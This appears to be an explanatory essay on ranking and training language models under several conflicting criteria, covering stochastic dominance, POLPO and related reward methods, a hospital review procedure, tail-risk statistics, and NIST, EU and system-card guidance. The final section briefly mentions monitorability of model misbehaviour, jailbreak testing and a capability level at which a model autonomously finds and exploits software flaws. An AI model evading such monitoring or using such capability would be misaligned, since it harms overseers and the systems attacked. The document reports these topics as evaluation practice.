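A model's score vector usually averages its results over many prompts, which hides how often it does badly. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, identify three difficulties in comparing classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). First, the criteria may conflict even on one dataset. Second, a classifier that dominates on one dataset may not dominate on the next. Third, the datasets are only a sample of those on which people might use the classifiers. The same difficulties arise when comparing chatbots across prompts.

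*Stochastic dominance* deals with the second difficulty. Suppose that chatbot A scores (5, 5) for accuracy and usefulness on one prompt and (8, 8) on another, while chatbot B scores (7, 7) on the first and (4, 4) on the second. Neither does better on both prompts. But A's better answer beats B's better answer on both criteria, and A's worse answer beats B's worse answer. If the two prompts are equally common, A has the higher average value under every function $u$ that gives more value to better answers:

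$$\frac{u(5,5) + u(8,8)}{2} > \frac{u(4,4) + u(7,7)}{2}$$

So the reviewer can rank A above B without choosing weights, and without assuming that the criteria add up.

*Generalized stochastic dominance*, or GSD, also uses the sizes of differences, but only on criteria where they mean something. Human grades from 1 to 5 show which text is better, without showing by how much. An automatic measure may show both. Suppose that all of the texts get the same human grade, that system C scores 6 on an automatic measure for both prompts, and that system D scores 4 and 7. Ordinary stochastic dominance can't rank the two, because D produced both the best text and the worst. If differences on the automatic measure are meaningful, the step from 4 to 6 must be worth at least as much as the smaller step from 6 to 7:

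$$u(6) - u(4) \ge u(7) - u(6), \quad \text{and so} \quad 2u(6) \ge u(4) + u(7)$$

C therefore dominates D. In general, let $\Phi(S,P)$ be the score vector that system $S$ earns on prompt $P$, and let $U$ be the set of all value functions that respect both the order of the scores and the meaningful differences. Then

$$S \text{ dominates } S' \iff \text{average of } u(\Phi(S,P)) \ge \text{average of } u(\Phi(S',P)) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

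To check this, a computer looks for the value function in $U$ that is least favourable to $S$. If $S$ still scores at least as high as the alternative, $S$ dominates it. The search is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve.

According to Jansen and colleagues, GSD usually ranks more pairs than a Pareto analysis does, because information about differences rules out some value functions, so fewer functions have to agree. They also provide a threshold, $\delta$, which excludes value functions that assign almost no value to a real difference. Raising $\delta$ lets GSD rank more pairs but requires a stronger assumption. The *GSD-front* is the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates under GSD.

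GSD can also leave a pair unranked when a comparison of averages would rank it. A policy that sends R1, R2 and R3 equally often averages (6, 6, 6), which dominates the (5, 5, 5) of a policy that always sends R4. But if the reviewer's marks show only order, one permitted value function gives 1 to any response scoring at least 5 on every criterion and 0 to the rest. Under this function, the policy that always sends R4 is worth 1 and the mixed policy is worth 0, so the mixed policy doesn't dominate. For a safety reviewer, this gives GSD a considerable advantage over a Pareto front of average scores.

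### Testing whether a system is on the front

The third difficulty is that the prompts are only a sample. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a statistical test. The test assumes that a particular system is *not* on the GSD-front and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. It compares the system with each rival in turn and calculates how unusual the observed difference would be if the scores were reshuffled at random. The system counts as on the front only if every comparison is significant.

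*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* used the test to check whether human text still belongs on the front alongside the output of a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Researchers would normally use the test on a new text generation method they are proposing. The study took 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews texts. Each prompt had one human continuation and five by the model, one per decoding strategy, for a total of 300 texts. The criteria were an automatic quality measure called Q\*Text and separate grades from 1 to 5 by two raters, who didn't know where each text came from.

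All five comparisons were significant at the 5% level, so human text counts as being on the front. Some of the decoding strategies may be on the front too, so this doesn't show that human text dominates the model's text. The finding is fragile. The study calculated that four of the five comparisons would stay significant if at most one of the 50 prompts came from an entirely different source, and the fifth if at most three did. All five have to be significant, so the conclusion can tolerate only one such prompt.

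The choice of criteria raises two further doubts. The raters were two of the study's authors, who may judge text differently from ordinary readers. Q\*Text also combines coherence, diversity and predictability in a single formula, so although the method avoids weighing the automatic score against human grades, it still relies on a fixed trade-off among those three qualities. Treating each rater as a criterion is more attractive because it keeps disagreement between people visible, and one system can dominate another only if its advantage doesn't depend on whose grades count for more.

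Few researchers use such methods. The same study surveyed papers on text generation and found that the share reporting several measures separately rose from 83.9% in 2022 to 88.0% in 2024, while the share analysing the measures jointly fell from 10.2% to 7.6%.

### Moving along a front

GSD doesn't promise a short list either, and somebody who needs one language model can't read 487 reports. Javaloy and colleagues therefore accept that the user has to state a preference, and try to make the statement easier to interpret. Their method, COPA, first replaces each score with the share of models that do better on that criterion. A value of 0.10 means that 10% of the models are better, whether the criterion is exam accuracy or kilograms of carbon dioxide. With $r_k$ for this value and $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, COPA selects the model with the smallest

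$$\Big( (w_1 r_1)^p + (w_2 r_2)^p + \dots + (w_m r_m)^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

The user chooses the weights and $p$, which controls how heavily one bad result counts. If $p$ is 1, the formula is a weighted average of ranks. As $p$ increases, the worst rank matters more, and in the limit only the largest $w_k r_k$ counts, as in a Chebyshev score. The table applies the formula to the medicines question, with a weight of 1 on each criterion. The lowest value in each column is in bold.

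| Response | Share better on safety, accuracy, usefulness | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 3$ | Largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| R2 | 0.2, 0, 0.6 | **0.8** | **0.63** | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| R3 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| R4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.69 | **0.58** | **0.4** |
| R5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.6 |

R2 wins when $p$ is 1 because R5 is on the list, which is also why R2 won the Borda count. R4 wins when $p$ is 3 or more. Javaloy and colleagues note that a finite $p$ always selects a model on the front but may be unable to reach some models there. Using only the largest value can reach every model on the front, but the result is more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which are hard to set when there are many criteria.

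COPA was compared on the Open LLM Leaderboard with a plain weighted sum and two older methods, SAW and AHP, with performance and emissions given equal importance. The selected entries were based on the models below.

| Method | Selected model | Average score | Place on score | Emissions | Place on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | top 1% | 3.53 kg | top 87% |
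| SAW | GPT-2 | 6.0 | top 91% | 0.04 kg | top 0.05% |
| AHP | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | top 7% | 0.62 kg | top 21% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | top 17% | 0.60 kg | top 18% |

When task performance and emissions are given equal importance, the plain sum and SAW select unbalanced models, one among the worst for emissions and the other barely able to do the tasks. COPA selects a model in the top 18% on both criteria, and its selections spread fairly evenly along the Pareto front as the user changes the weight on emissions.

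AHP's choice still looks better to me than it does on COPA's scale, and it would to most users, because Falcon3-7B scores 5.6 points higher and emits only about 20 grams more carbon dioxide.

The difference in emissions is about 3%, but so many models have similar emissions that this difference moves Falcon3-7B down by almost three percentage points. Ranks don't show how large the gaps between scores are, and Javaloy and colleagues warn users to check the original scores before making a final decision.

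Ranks are also less informative on short lists. If the listed models are a random sample of possible models, the standard error of a rank is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. That is about 1 percentage point for the 2,148 models on the leaderboard, but 18 points for the eight in DecodingTrust. With only five responses to a medical question, "better than 60% of the others" means little, so a reviewer would do better to read all five.

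## Do models learn better from partial orders than from a single score?

A model writes thousands of responses during training, too many for people to read, so a program compares them. The program's comparison rule determines what the model learns. Most rules reduce each response to a single score, which ranks many pairs that dominance leaves unranked. If those extra comparisons are arbitrary, the model might learn better without them.

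Researchers can test this with *reinforcement learning from automatic checks*. The model writes several responses to a prompt, programs called verifiers check each one, and training makes the more successful responses more probable. When the response is code, each verifier runs one test. When it is prose, a verifier might check the length or the format. Developers usually turn the results into one of two rewards:

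- The *all-pass reward* is 1 if a response passes every check and 0 otherwise.
- The *share-passed reward* is the fraction of checks that a response passes.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group, meaning the responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

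A positive *advantage* $A_i$ makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Adding up the rankings

Yamashita and colleagues propose a method that needs no reward, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). The table shows how each method changes the probabilities of the three programs in their example, where the first program dominates the third and no other pair is ordered. Scales differ between columns, so only the signs and proportions matter.

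| Program | Tests passed | All-pass reward | Share-passed reward | POLPO, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | +1.41 | +0.5 |
| Second | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Third | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 |

The all-pass reward teaches the model nothing. The share-passed reward makes the second program less likely, although no other program passes test three.

POLPO gives each response $y$ a score based on how much more probable it has become since training began. With $\pi$ for the current model, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for a constant that sets the scale,

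$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, turns these scores into probabilities of complete rankings. A response with score $s$ has weight $w = e^s$. Each response's probability of being ranked first is proportional to its weight. Second place is then chosen the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all complete rankings consistent with the dominance relations and trains the language model to increase the total.

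Three rankings put the first program above the third. Suppose the first program's weight is 2 and the third's is 1.

| Ranking | Probability if the second program's weight is 1 | If it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 1/4 | 8/35 |
| First, third, second | 1/4 | 2/35 |
| Second, first, third | 1/6 | 8/21 |
| Total | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The total is always $w_1/(w_1+w_3)$, so the second program has no influence on the comparison. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but many of these leave the same subset of responses still to be ranked at some point, so the calculation needs at most 256 subsets. In the coding experiments, the calculation added less than 0.1% to the training time.

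The checks in these experiments are all pass-or-fail, but the method accepts any consistent partial order. For the medicines question, it would sum over the 40 rankings compatible with dominance. Training would at first make R2 and R4 more likely by equal amounts, make R5 less likely, and have no direct effect on R1 or R3. Training on total scores would instead make R4 less likely, because its 15 points are below the group's average of 16.2.

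### The FizzBuzz experiment

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the input itself otherwise. The learner, which is not a language model, fills three slots in a fixed program, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. The program uses the first slot whose divisor divides the input. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate check, and only two of about 5.5 million combinations pass them all.

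The table shows how many of five training runs reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program within 512,000 attempts.

| Method | Divisors 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, share-passed reward | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| POLPO, ranking by share passed | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| POLPO, ranking by dominance | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With dominance, POLPO needed about 100,000 attempts or slightly fewer, on average, for each pair of divisors.

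When the divisors are 3 and 11, only 33 should produce "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 attempts, GRPO with the share-passed reward passed 98.07% of checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, while POLPO had a 99.28% chance of getting it right. Two imperfect programs show how this can happen. The first tests for 3 and then 11, so it fails only on 33 and passes 59 checks. The second tests for 33 and then 3 but wastes its third slot, so it fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55 and passes 56. The first program needs changes to two slots and the second to only one, yet the first gets the higher share-passed reward, whereas dominance ranks neither above the other.

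A weight above 4 on the check for 33 would reverse that order. But the developer would have to know in advance which check needed the extra weight, and POLPO succeeded without this knowledge.

### Results with language models

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. Yamashita and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on 374 problems, with eight responses per problem, and tested them on 500 others. The figures are averages and standard deviations, over three runs, of the percentage of test problems for which the model's program passed every test.

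| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.00 | 62.40 |
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.47 ± 0.95 | 66.53 ± 0.31 |
| GRPO, share-passed reward | 42.47 ± 0.64 | 66.60 ± 0.53 |
| Pairwise Pareto | 39.73 ± 2.30 | 66.27 ± 0.76 |
| POLPO, ranking by share passed | 42.00 ± 1.91 | 67.40 ± 2.11 |
| POLPO, ranking by dominance | 44.73 ± 0.61 | 67.93 ± 0.83 |

*Pairwise Pareto* is a simpler method that applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each case of dominance separately. With the smaller model, POLPO solves about 11 more problems out of 500 than the better GRPO version, which is a large lead compared with the variation between runs. With the larger model, it solves about 7 more, and three runs are too few to be confident that this lead is real.

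The other coding results come from a single run per method, so we can't tell how much of any lead is luck. POLPO solved 25.9% of the introductory programming problems in APPS, and the best rival solved 24.3%. After training on another collection, AceCode, POLPO solved three more of the 164 problems in the stricter version of HumanEval than GRPO did, and tied with all-pass GRPO on the original version.

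The pairwise method did much better at following instructions. On IFM5, a dataset of prompts with one to five requirements such as format rules, POLPO met every requirement in 61.3% of test prompts and the pairwise method in 61.0%. GRPO did so in 57.1% with the share-passed reward and 56.4% with the all-pass reward. Dominance seems to account for most of the improvement here, and adding up complete rankings for little of it. On MulDimIF, a similar dataset, the differences were smaller, with POLPO at 90.1% and share-passed GRPO at 89.1%.

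MathIF combines mathematics problems with instructions about how to write the answer. When the model answered without first reasoning at length, POLPO followed every instruction in 81.4% of cases but solved 26.9% of the problems correctly. All-pass GRPO scored 55.7% and 31.4%, so neither method dominates the other. On the main measure, the share of answers that were correct and followed every instruction, POLPO led by 21.4% to 20.2%, a difference of five prompts out of 420, again from one run.

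### Does the partial order explain the gain?

To find out which part of POLPO matters, Yamashita and colleagues tested two more versions on MBPP. One kept the method but compared only fully correct programs with the rest. The other used the Pareto comparisons in GRPO. Neither beat ordinary GRPO, and the researchers conclude that POLPO's improvement appears to need both dominance and the sum over rankings. However, both versions used GRPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. POLPO's rate was 2.5 times as high for the smaller model and five times as high for the larger one, so step size could explain some of the difference.

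Replacing dominance with a ranking by share passed is a cleaner test because the learning rate stayed the same. This change lowered the smaller model's result from 44.73% to 42.00%. The larger model's result differed by half a point, which is well within the variation between runs.

Genuine partial orders, with both dominance and a conflict in the same group, were also rare. They made up at most about 7% of groups for the smaller model on MBPP and 2% for the larger. In most groups, the eight programs either had identical results or formed a ranking with ties, in which case counting passed tests gives exactly the same comparisons as dominance. Small differences can build up during training, but 2% of groups is a narrow basis for claiming that a model learns more from a partial order than from a count. APPS and AceCode are a better test because 14% to 23% of their groups were genuinely partial,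 but each has only one run per method and neither includes the version that ranks by share of tests passed.

POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another. R1, R2 and R3 on their own would be such a group. Conflict between criteria rarely caused this in these experiments, where groups with different results but no dominance made up at most 1.3% of the total. The problem would be much worse with many finely graded criteria. With eight such criteria, all independent, and eight responses, at least 78% of groups would contain no dominance.

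When neither response in a pair dominates the other, one option is to create a new response that dominates both. For example, a response scoring (9, 6, 9) would dominate both R1 and R3. Li and colleagues, who counted how often labels conflict in HelpSteer, found that such conflicts hurt training. In their method, the model generates Pareto-optimal responses, which replace the conflicting pairs as training examples. This method reached a better Pareto front than the methods they compared it with.

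The biggest gap in the evidence for POLPO is that Yamashita and colleagues tested only one weighted sum, the share-passed reward, which uses equal weights. Their results show that POLPO can beat two common rewards, but not that it beats a weighted sum with well-chosen weights.

### Rescaling each reward separately

A method could recover some of the information that GRPO loses while still using a single score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO adds the rewards before it rescales them. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second response earns both. GDPO rescales each reward within the group before adding them, which doubles the advantages to −1.41 and +1.41 when the second response earns both rewards.

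This doesn't solve the problem of conflicting checks. In the example of three programs, GDPO still makes the second program less likely. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. If the rewards have equal weights, their contributions cancel exactly under the paper's formula, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here.

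In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for keeping to the limit. For both methods, they tried four weights on the length reward, from 1 down to 0.25. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Giving the length reward only for correct answers, a form of priority, worked better. The results below are for AIME, a mathematics competition.

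| Method | Length reward | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Only correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Only correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO dominates GRPO under either length reward. Neither version of GDPO dominates the other, because one is 4.6 points more accurate but produces more long answers, so a developer still has to choose between them. GDPO's advantage may depend on the task. When Yamashita and colleagues adapted it to MBPP, it reached 36.47% with the smaller model, six points below share-passed GRPO.

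### Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) was an early attempt to train on conflicting criteria without a fixed weight. A reward model predicts how helpful a response is, and a cost model predicts how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The weight on harm rises while the model being trained exceeds the limit and falls once it meets it.

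Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO) has no limit of this kind. It works with *gradients*. A criterion's gradient $g_k$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that criterion's score fastest. An older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, combines the gradients with non-negative weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, chosen to make the combination as short as possible:

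$$\min_{\alpha} \; \lVert \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_m g_m \rVert^2$$

A small step in the resulting direction improves every criterion, unless no direction improves them all. In that case the model is at a *Pareto stationary* point, although a very different model might still dominate it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied HelpSteer) object in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO) that this algorithm improves all criteria at the same rate, even if one has far more room to improve. For example, if two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 3, the algorithm gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and both criteria improve equally fast. The standard version of GAPO first divides each gradient by its length, so the second criterion improves three times as fast as the first.

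They trained Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with these results.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

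GAPO dominates Safe RLHF and multiple-gradient descent. The comparison with Safe RLHF is a little unfair. Safe RLHF limits average harm, and the starting model already met that limit even though nearly a third of its responses were harmful, so the limit created no pressure to reduce harm further. The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, but GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF on a separate set of prompts.

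Only a second comparison, with P-GAPO, includes a weighted sum. P-GAPO is a version that lets the user set priorities. It was mostly better at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a single model that receives the user's priorities in the prompt reached a Pareto front comparable to that of models trained separately on different weighted sums. Neither result suggests that developers lose much by using a weighted sum, provided they try several weights.

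### Training for several trade-offs

If the right trade-off isn't known during training, a model can learn to offer several. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model to write a set of answers that specialise in different trade-offs, so that a search program can choose among them. In the medicines question, the set might contain R1, R2 and R3. When a search followed, the method matched or beat the strongest single-reward methods across four tasks. This result supports training for varied answers more than it supports partial orders, and somebody still has to specify what the search program should look for.

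*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) presents ParetoPO, a method that trains AI agents to complete tasks without using tools wastefully. Its first stage keeps changing the weights in a weighted sum to explore different trade-offs, but it can reach only those that some choice of weights would select. Its second stage refines the model by Pareto ranking. Yamashita and colleagues describe ParetoPrompt, a 2025 method that compares prompts instead of responses and learns from cases in which one prompt dominates another.

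### Why passing tests is different

In all of POLPO's experiments, a single response can pass every check, which makes dominance unusually useful. Such a response dominates every response that fails a check, and it ranks first under any set of positive weights. The conflicts between partly correct programs are temporary, so the developer never has to decide whether one test matters more than another.

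Often no response is both the most helpful and the most harmless, as with the prompt about becoming a serial killer. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that no policy is best on every objective at once, so its method maximises one objective while setting minimums for the others.

Suppose that before training, a chatbot answers the medicines question only with R1 and R3, and it gives R3, the least safe response, 90% of the time. R1 and R3 are incomparable, so POLPO gets no training signal from the pair, and the chatbot still gives R3 90% of the time after training.

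## How can safety reviewers use these rankings?

A safety reviewer usually has only a handful of outputs to compare, far fewer than a training program does. She has to accept or reject each one and may later have to defend the decision to a patient or a regulator. Dominance alone won't get her that far, but she can combine it with minimum levels and weights in this order:

1. Choose the criteria, the minimum levels, the tolerance and a range of weights before seeing any results.
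2. Score every output on each criterion separately, if possible with a different rater for each criterion.
3. Reject every output that falls below a minimum level.
4. Remove each output that another remaining output dominates, ignoring differences within the tolerance.
5. Rank the outputs that are left under many weights from the chosen range.
6. Pick one, and record what the choice gives up, who accepted the loss and what would reopen the decision.

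### The five responses under review

Suppose a hospital reviews the chatbot's five answers about the two medicines. It sets a minimum score of 5 for safety and 4 for accuracy, but none for usefulness, because a patient who gets an unhelpful answer can still ask a pharmacist. The tolerance is one point each for accuracy and usefulness, and zero for safety. Each criterion must have between 20% and 50% of the weight.

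R3 fails on safety and R1 fails on accuracy. Of the three that pass, R5 drops out because R2 and R4 both dominate it. R4 stays because it is two points more useful than R2, which exceeds the one-point tolerance. With equal weights, R2 scores 6 and R4 scores 5, and R2 also scores higher under every other set of weights in the hospital's range. The gap is smallest with weights of 0.3 for safety, 0.2 for accuracy and 0.5 for usefulness, where R2 scores 5.1 and R4 scores 5.0.

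R4 is an unsupported output on the full list, but not on this shorter one. With R1 and R3 removed, weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 would put R4 first, by 5.0 to 4.5. If the hospital had allowed every possible set of weights, R4 would rank first for 22% of them. A reviewer who tests weights before applying the minimum levels would not see that R4 can rank first.

The hospital sends R2. It might record that R2 scores one point higher than R4 on safety and four points higher on accuracy, but two points lower on usefulness, which the chief pharmacist accepted. The hospital will review the choice if new evidence about the interaction appears or if patients report that they can't follow the answer.

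The record should also mention that the procedure rejected R1, the safest of the five responses. This is easy to defend because R1 scores only 3 for accuracy, but a reader should be able to see that R1 was rejected because of a single minimum level. The table shows the result under other minimums.

| Minimum for safety, accuracy, usefulness | Pass | Left after step 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, none | R2, R4, R5 | R2, R4 | R2 |
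| 5, 3, none | R1, R2, R4, R5 | R1, R2, R4 | R1 if accuracy has less than a third of the weight, R2 if it has more |
| 5, 4, 4 | R4 | R4 | R4 |
| 7, 4, none | None | None | Refer the patient to a pharmacist |

Changing the weights within the hospital's range did not affect the choice, but moving a single minimum level by one point can bring R1 back. Reviewers who test their weights but not their minimum levels may therefore be testing the less important setting.

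The order of steps 3 and 4 matters only when the tolerance is above zero. With zero tolerance, any output that dominates a passing output must also pass. In the third row of the table, for example, only R4 passes. If the tolerance is two points on every criterion and the reviewer starts with dominance, R1 eliminates R4 but then fails the accuracy minimum. R2 and R3 also fail minimums, so no output remains.

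### Evidence and judgement

Steps 3 and 4 are calculations. The other steps mix facts that a researcher could check with choices that somebody has to make.

| Step | What evidence can settle | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum levels | How often harm follows a given score | How much harm is acceptable |
| Scoring | Whether a claim is true, and how much repeated scores vary | What the scoring instructions count as safe or useful |
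| Tolerance | The size of the scoring error | The smallest difference that matters to a user |
| Weights | What patients and pharmacists say they would trade | Whose answers count |
| Final choice | Which output wins under which weights | Whether the gain is worth the loss |

Scoring errors do the most damage near a minimum level. Suppose safety scores come out one point too high a quarter of the time. A response that deserves a 4 then has a 25% chance of passing a minimum of 5, and among ten such responses, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. Raising the minimum to 6 would stop them all, but it would also reject R4, whose score of 5 may be correct. R2 would still pass, which is another reason to prefer it.

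It is unclear whether reviewers decide better with several scores than with one. The crowdworkers who labelled responses for Dai and colleagues agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, but agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same cases, show one group the totals and the other the separate scores, and compare their decisions with the harm that followed. Separate scores could even make decisions worse, because a reviewer who already prefers R3 can pick a criterion on which it wins, which is a good reason to fix the minimum levels and the range of weights first.

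### From responses to models

A reviewer who approves a model can't read the millions of responses it will produce, so they have to judge it from a sample. Averaging scores across that sample can hide rare, severe failures.

Suppose two models each answer 10,000 test prompts. Model A scores 9 for safety every time. Model B scores 9 on 9,900 prompts, 10 on 90 prompts, and 0 on the other 10 prompts.

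| Safety measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Median | 9 | 9 |
| Average of the lowest 1% | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Average of the lowest 0.1% | 9.0 | 0 |
| Responses scoring below 5 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are disasters. At the same rate, a million conversations would contain about 1,000. The average of the lowest scores, which risk analysts call *expected shortfall* or *conditional value at risk*, reveals these failures only if it covers a small enough share of the responses. The lowest 1% would include the 10 disasters and 90 ordinary responses that are slightly better than necessary, and those 90 would offset most of the disasters' effect on the average.

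Averages can also make one model dominate another when it shouldn't. If the models are equally accurate and B averages 7.1 for usefulness against A's 7.0, B dominates A, and the reviewer removes A in step 4. Adding the share of responses that score below 5 for safety as a fourth criterion makes the two incomparable again. With a limit on that share, such as one response in 10,000, the reviewer would reject B.

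A small test can easily miss such failures. If a model fails severely with probability $p$ on each prompt, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ prompts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For model B, $p$ is 0.001, so a test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have a 37% chance of finding no failures, and one with 3,000 would have a 5% chance. If a test on $n$ prompts finds no failures, a reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/n$. To show that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a reviewer would need about three million conversations without a failure.

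Reviewers also look for failures deliberately, for example by trying to trick the model, which finds problems that a random sample would miss. But the share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how many ordinary users will come to harm, so the attack success rate and the rate of harm in ordinary use belong in separate columns.

### Trade-offs in official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. Its chapter on trade-offs, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhancing; and fair, with harmful bias under control. These characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate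 when data are sparse.

The chapter suggests several ways to combine the seven characteristics. It treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest, which works like a minimum level. It recommends balancing the characteristics according to context, which sounds like weighting. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". A reviewer who took that literally would rank outputs by their lowest score and choose R4. These ideas can be used together, as they are in the six steps, but NIST doesn't prescribe an order.

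NIST says that measurements can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that how to settle it depends on the values at stake. It says organisations should settle it openly and be able to justify the result. People also have to choose the metrics and the exact thresholds. According to Inside Tech Media's summary of the framework, measurement gives managers a traceable basis for decisions when characteristics conflict. In the hospital's review, the score table and the record from step 6 would provide that basis.

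The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, is closer to a decision rule. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, covers the large-scale dangers that come with those models, which it calls "systemic risks". For each such risk, a developer that signs the Code must define measurable tiers, or other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk, and explain which results would be acceptable. The developer may proceed only if every identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, however useful the model is.

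The condition on overall risk matters because separate limits can't detect how risks add up. Suppose a model poses five independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the limit for each is 1%. The model passes all five tests, yet the chance of at least one disaster that year is 4.9%. The Code leaves developers to explain how they judge the total, so they still face the problem of combining criteria, though they only have to combine dangers.

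The acceptance decision must include a safety margin. The European Commission's reasons include tests that miss some of what a model can do, improvements in the model after testing, and users who get round the safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer can restrict the model or add safeguards and then assess the risks again. So although failing a minimum level was final for R1 and R3, it doesn't have to be. A hospital could correct R1's account of the interaction and score R1 again.

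The written record required by the Code resembles step 6. The developer must justify why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision, including any outside input. The Code's timing requirement is weaker than step 1's. A developer has until two weeks before the model goes on the market to settle its framework, including the acceptance criteria, and by then it may well have seen the test results. It must explain later changes in a log, so the regulator can at least see when a threshold changed.

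AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead grades chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, according to how often they respond unsafely to prompts from twelve categories of hazard. A single grade is easy for a buyer to use, but it can hide a weakness in one category. In a test with 1,000 prompts in each of the twelve categories, one chatbot might give five unsafe responses in every category, while another might give 60 in one category and none elsewhere. Both would have an overall unsafe rate of 0.5%, but the second would respond unsafely to 6% of the prompts in its worst category. A buyer should therefore also read the grades for separate hazards.

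### System cards

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on dangerous capabilities, jailbreaks and other attacks, health, hallucinations, alignment and *monitorability* (whether people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model's reasoning and actions). The monitorability chapter is about 28 pages long and the hallucinations chapter is about one page, but readers can't tell from the contents list how much each result counted towards the release.

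OpenAI uses named levels for dangerous capabilities. *Path to Astra* defines the Critical level in cybersecurity as the point where a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. It didn't fail the review, but OpenAI had to apply stronger safeguards before releasing it. The level works as a conditional minimum, since more dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards.

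OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two models that the company released in November 2026, again assesses each danger under its own heading.

| Danger | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
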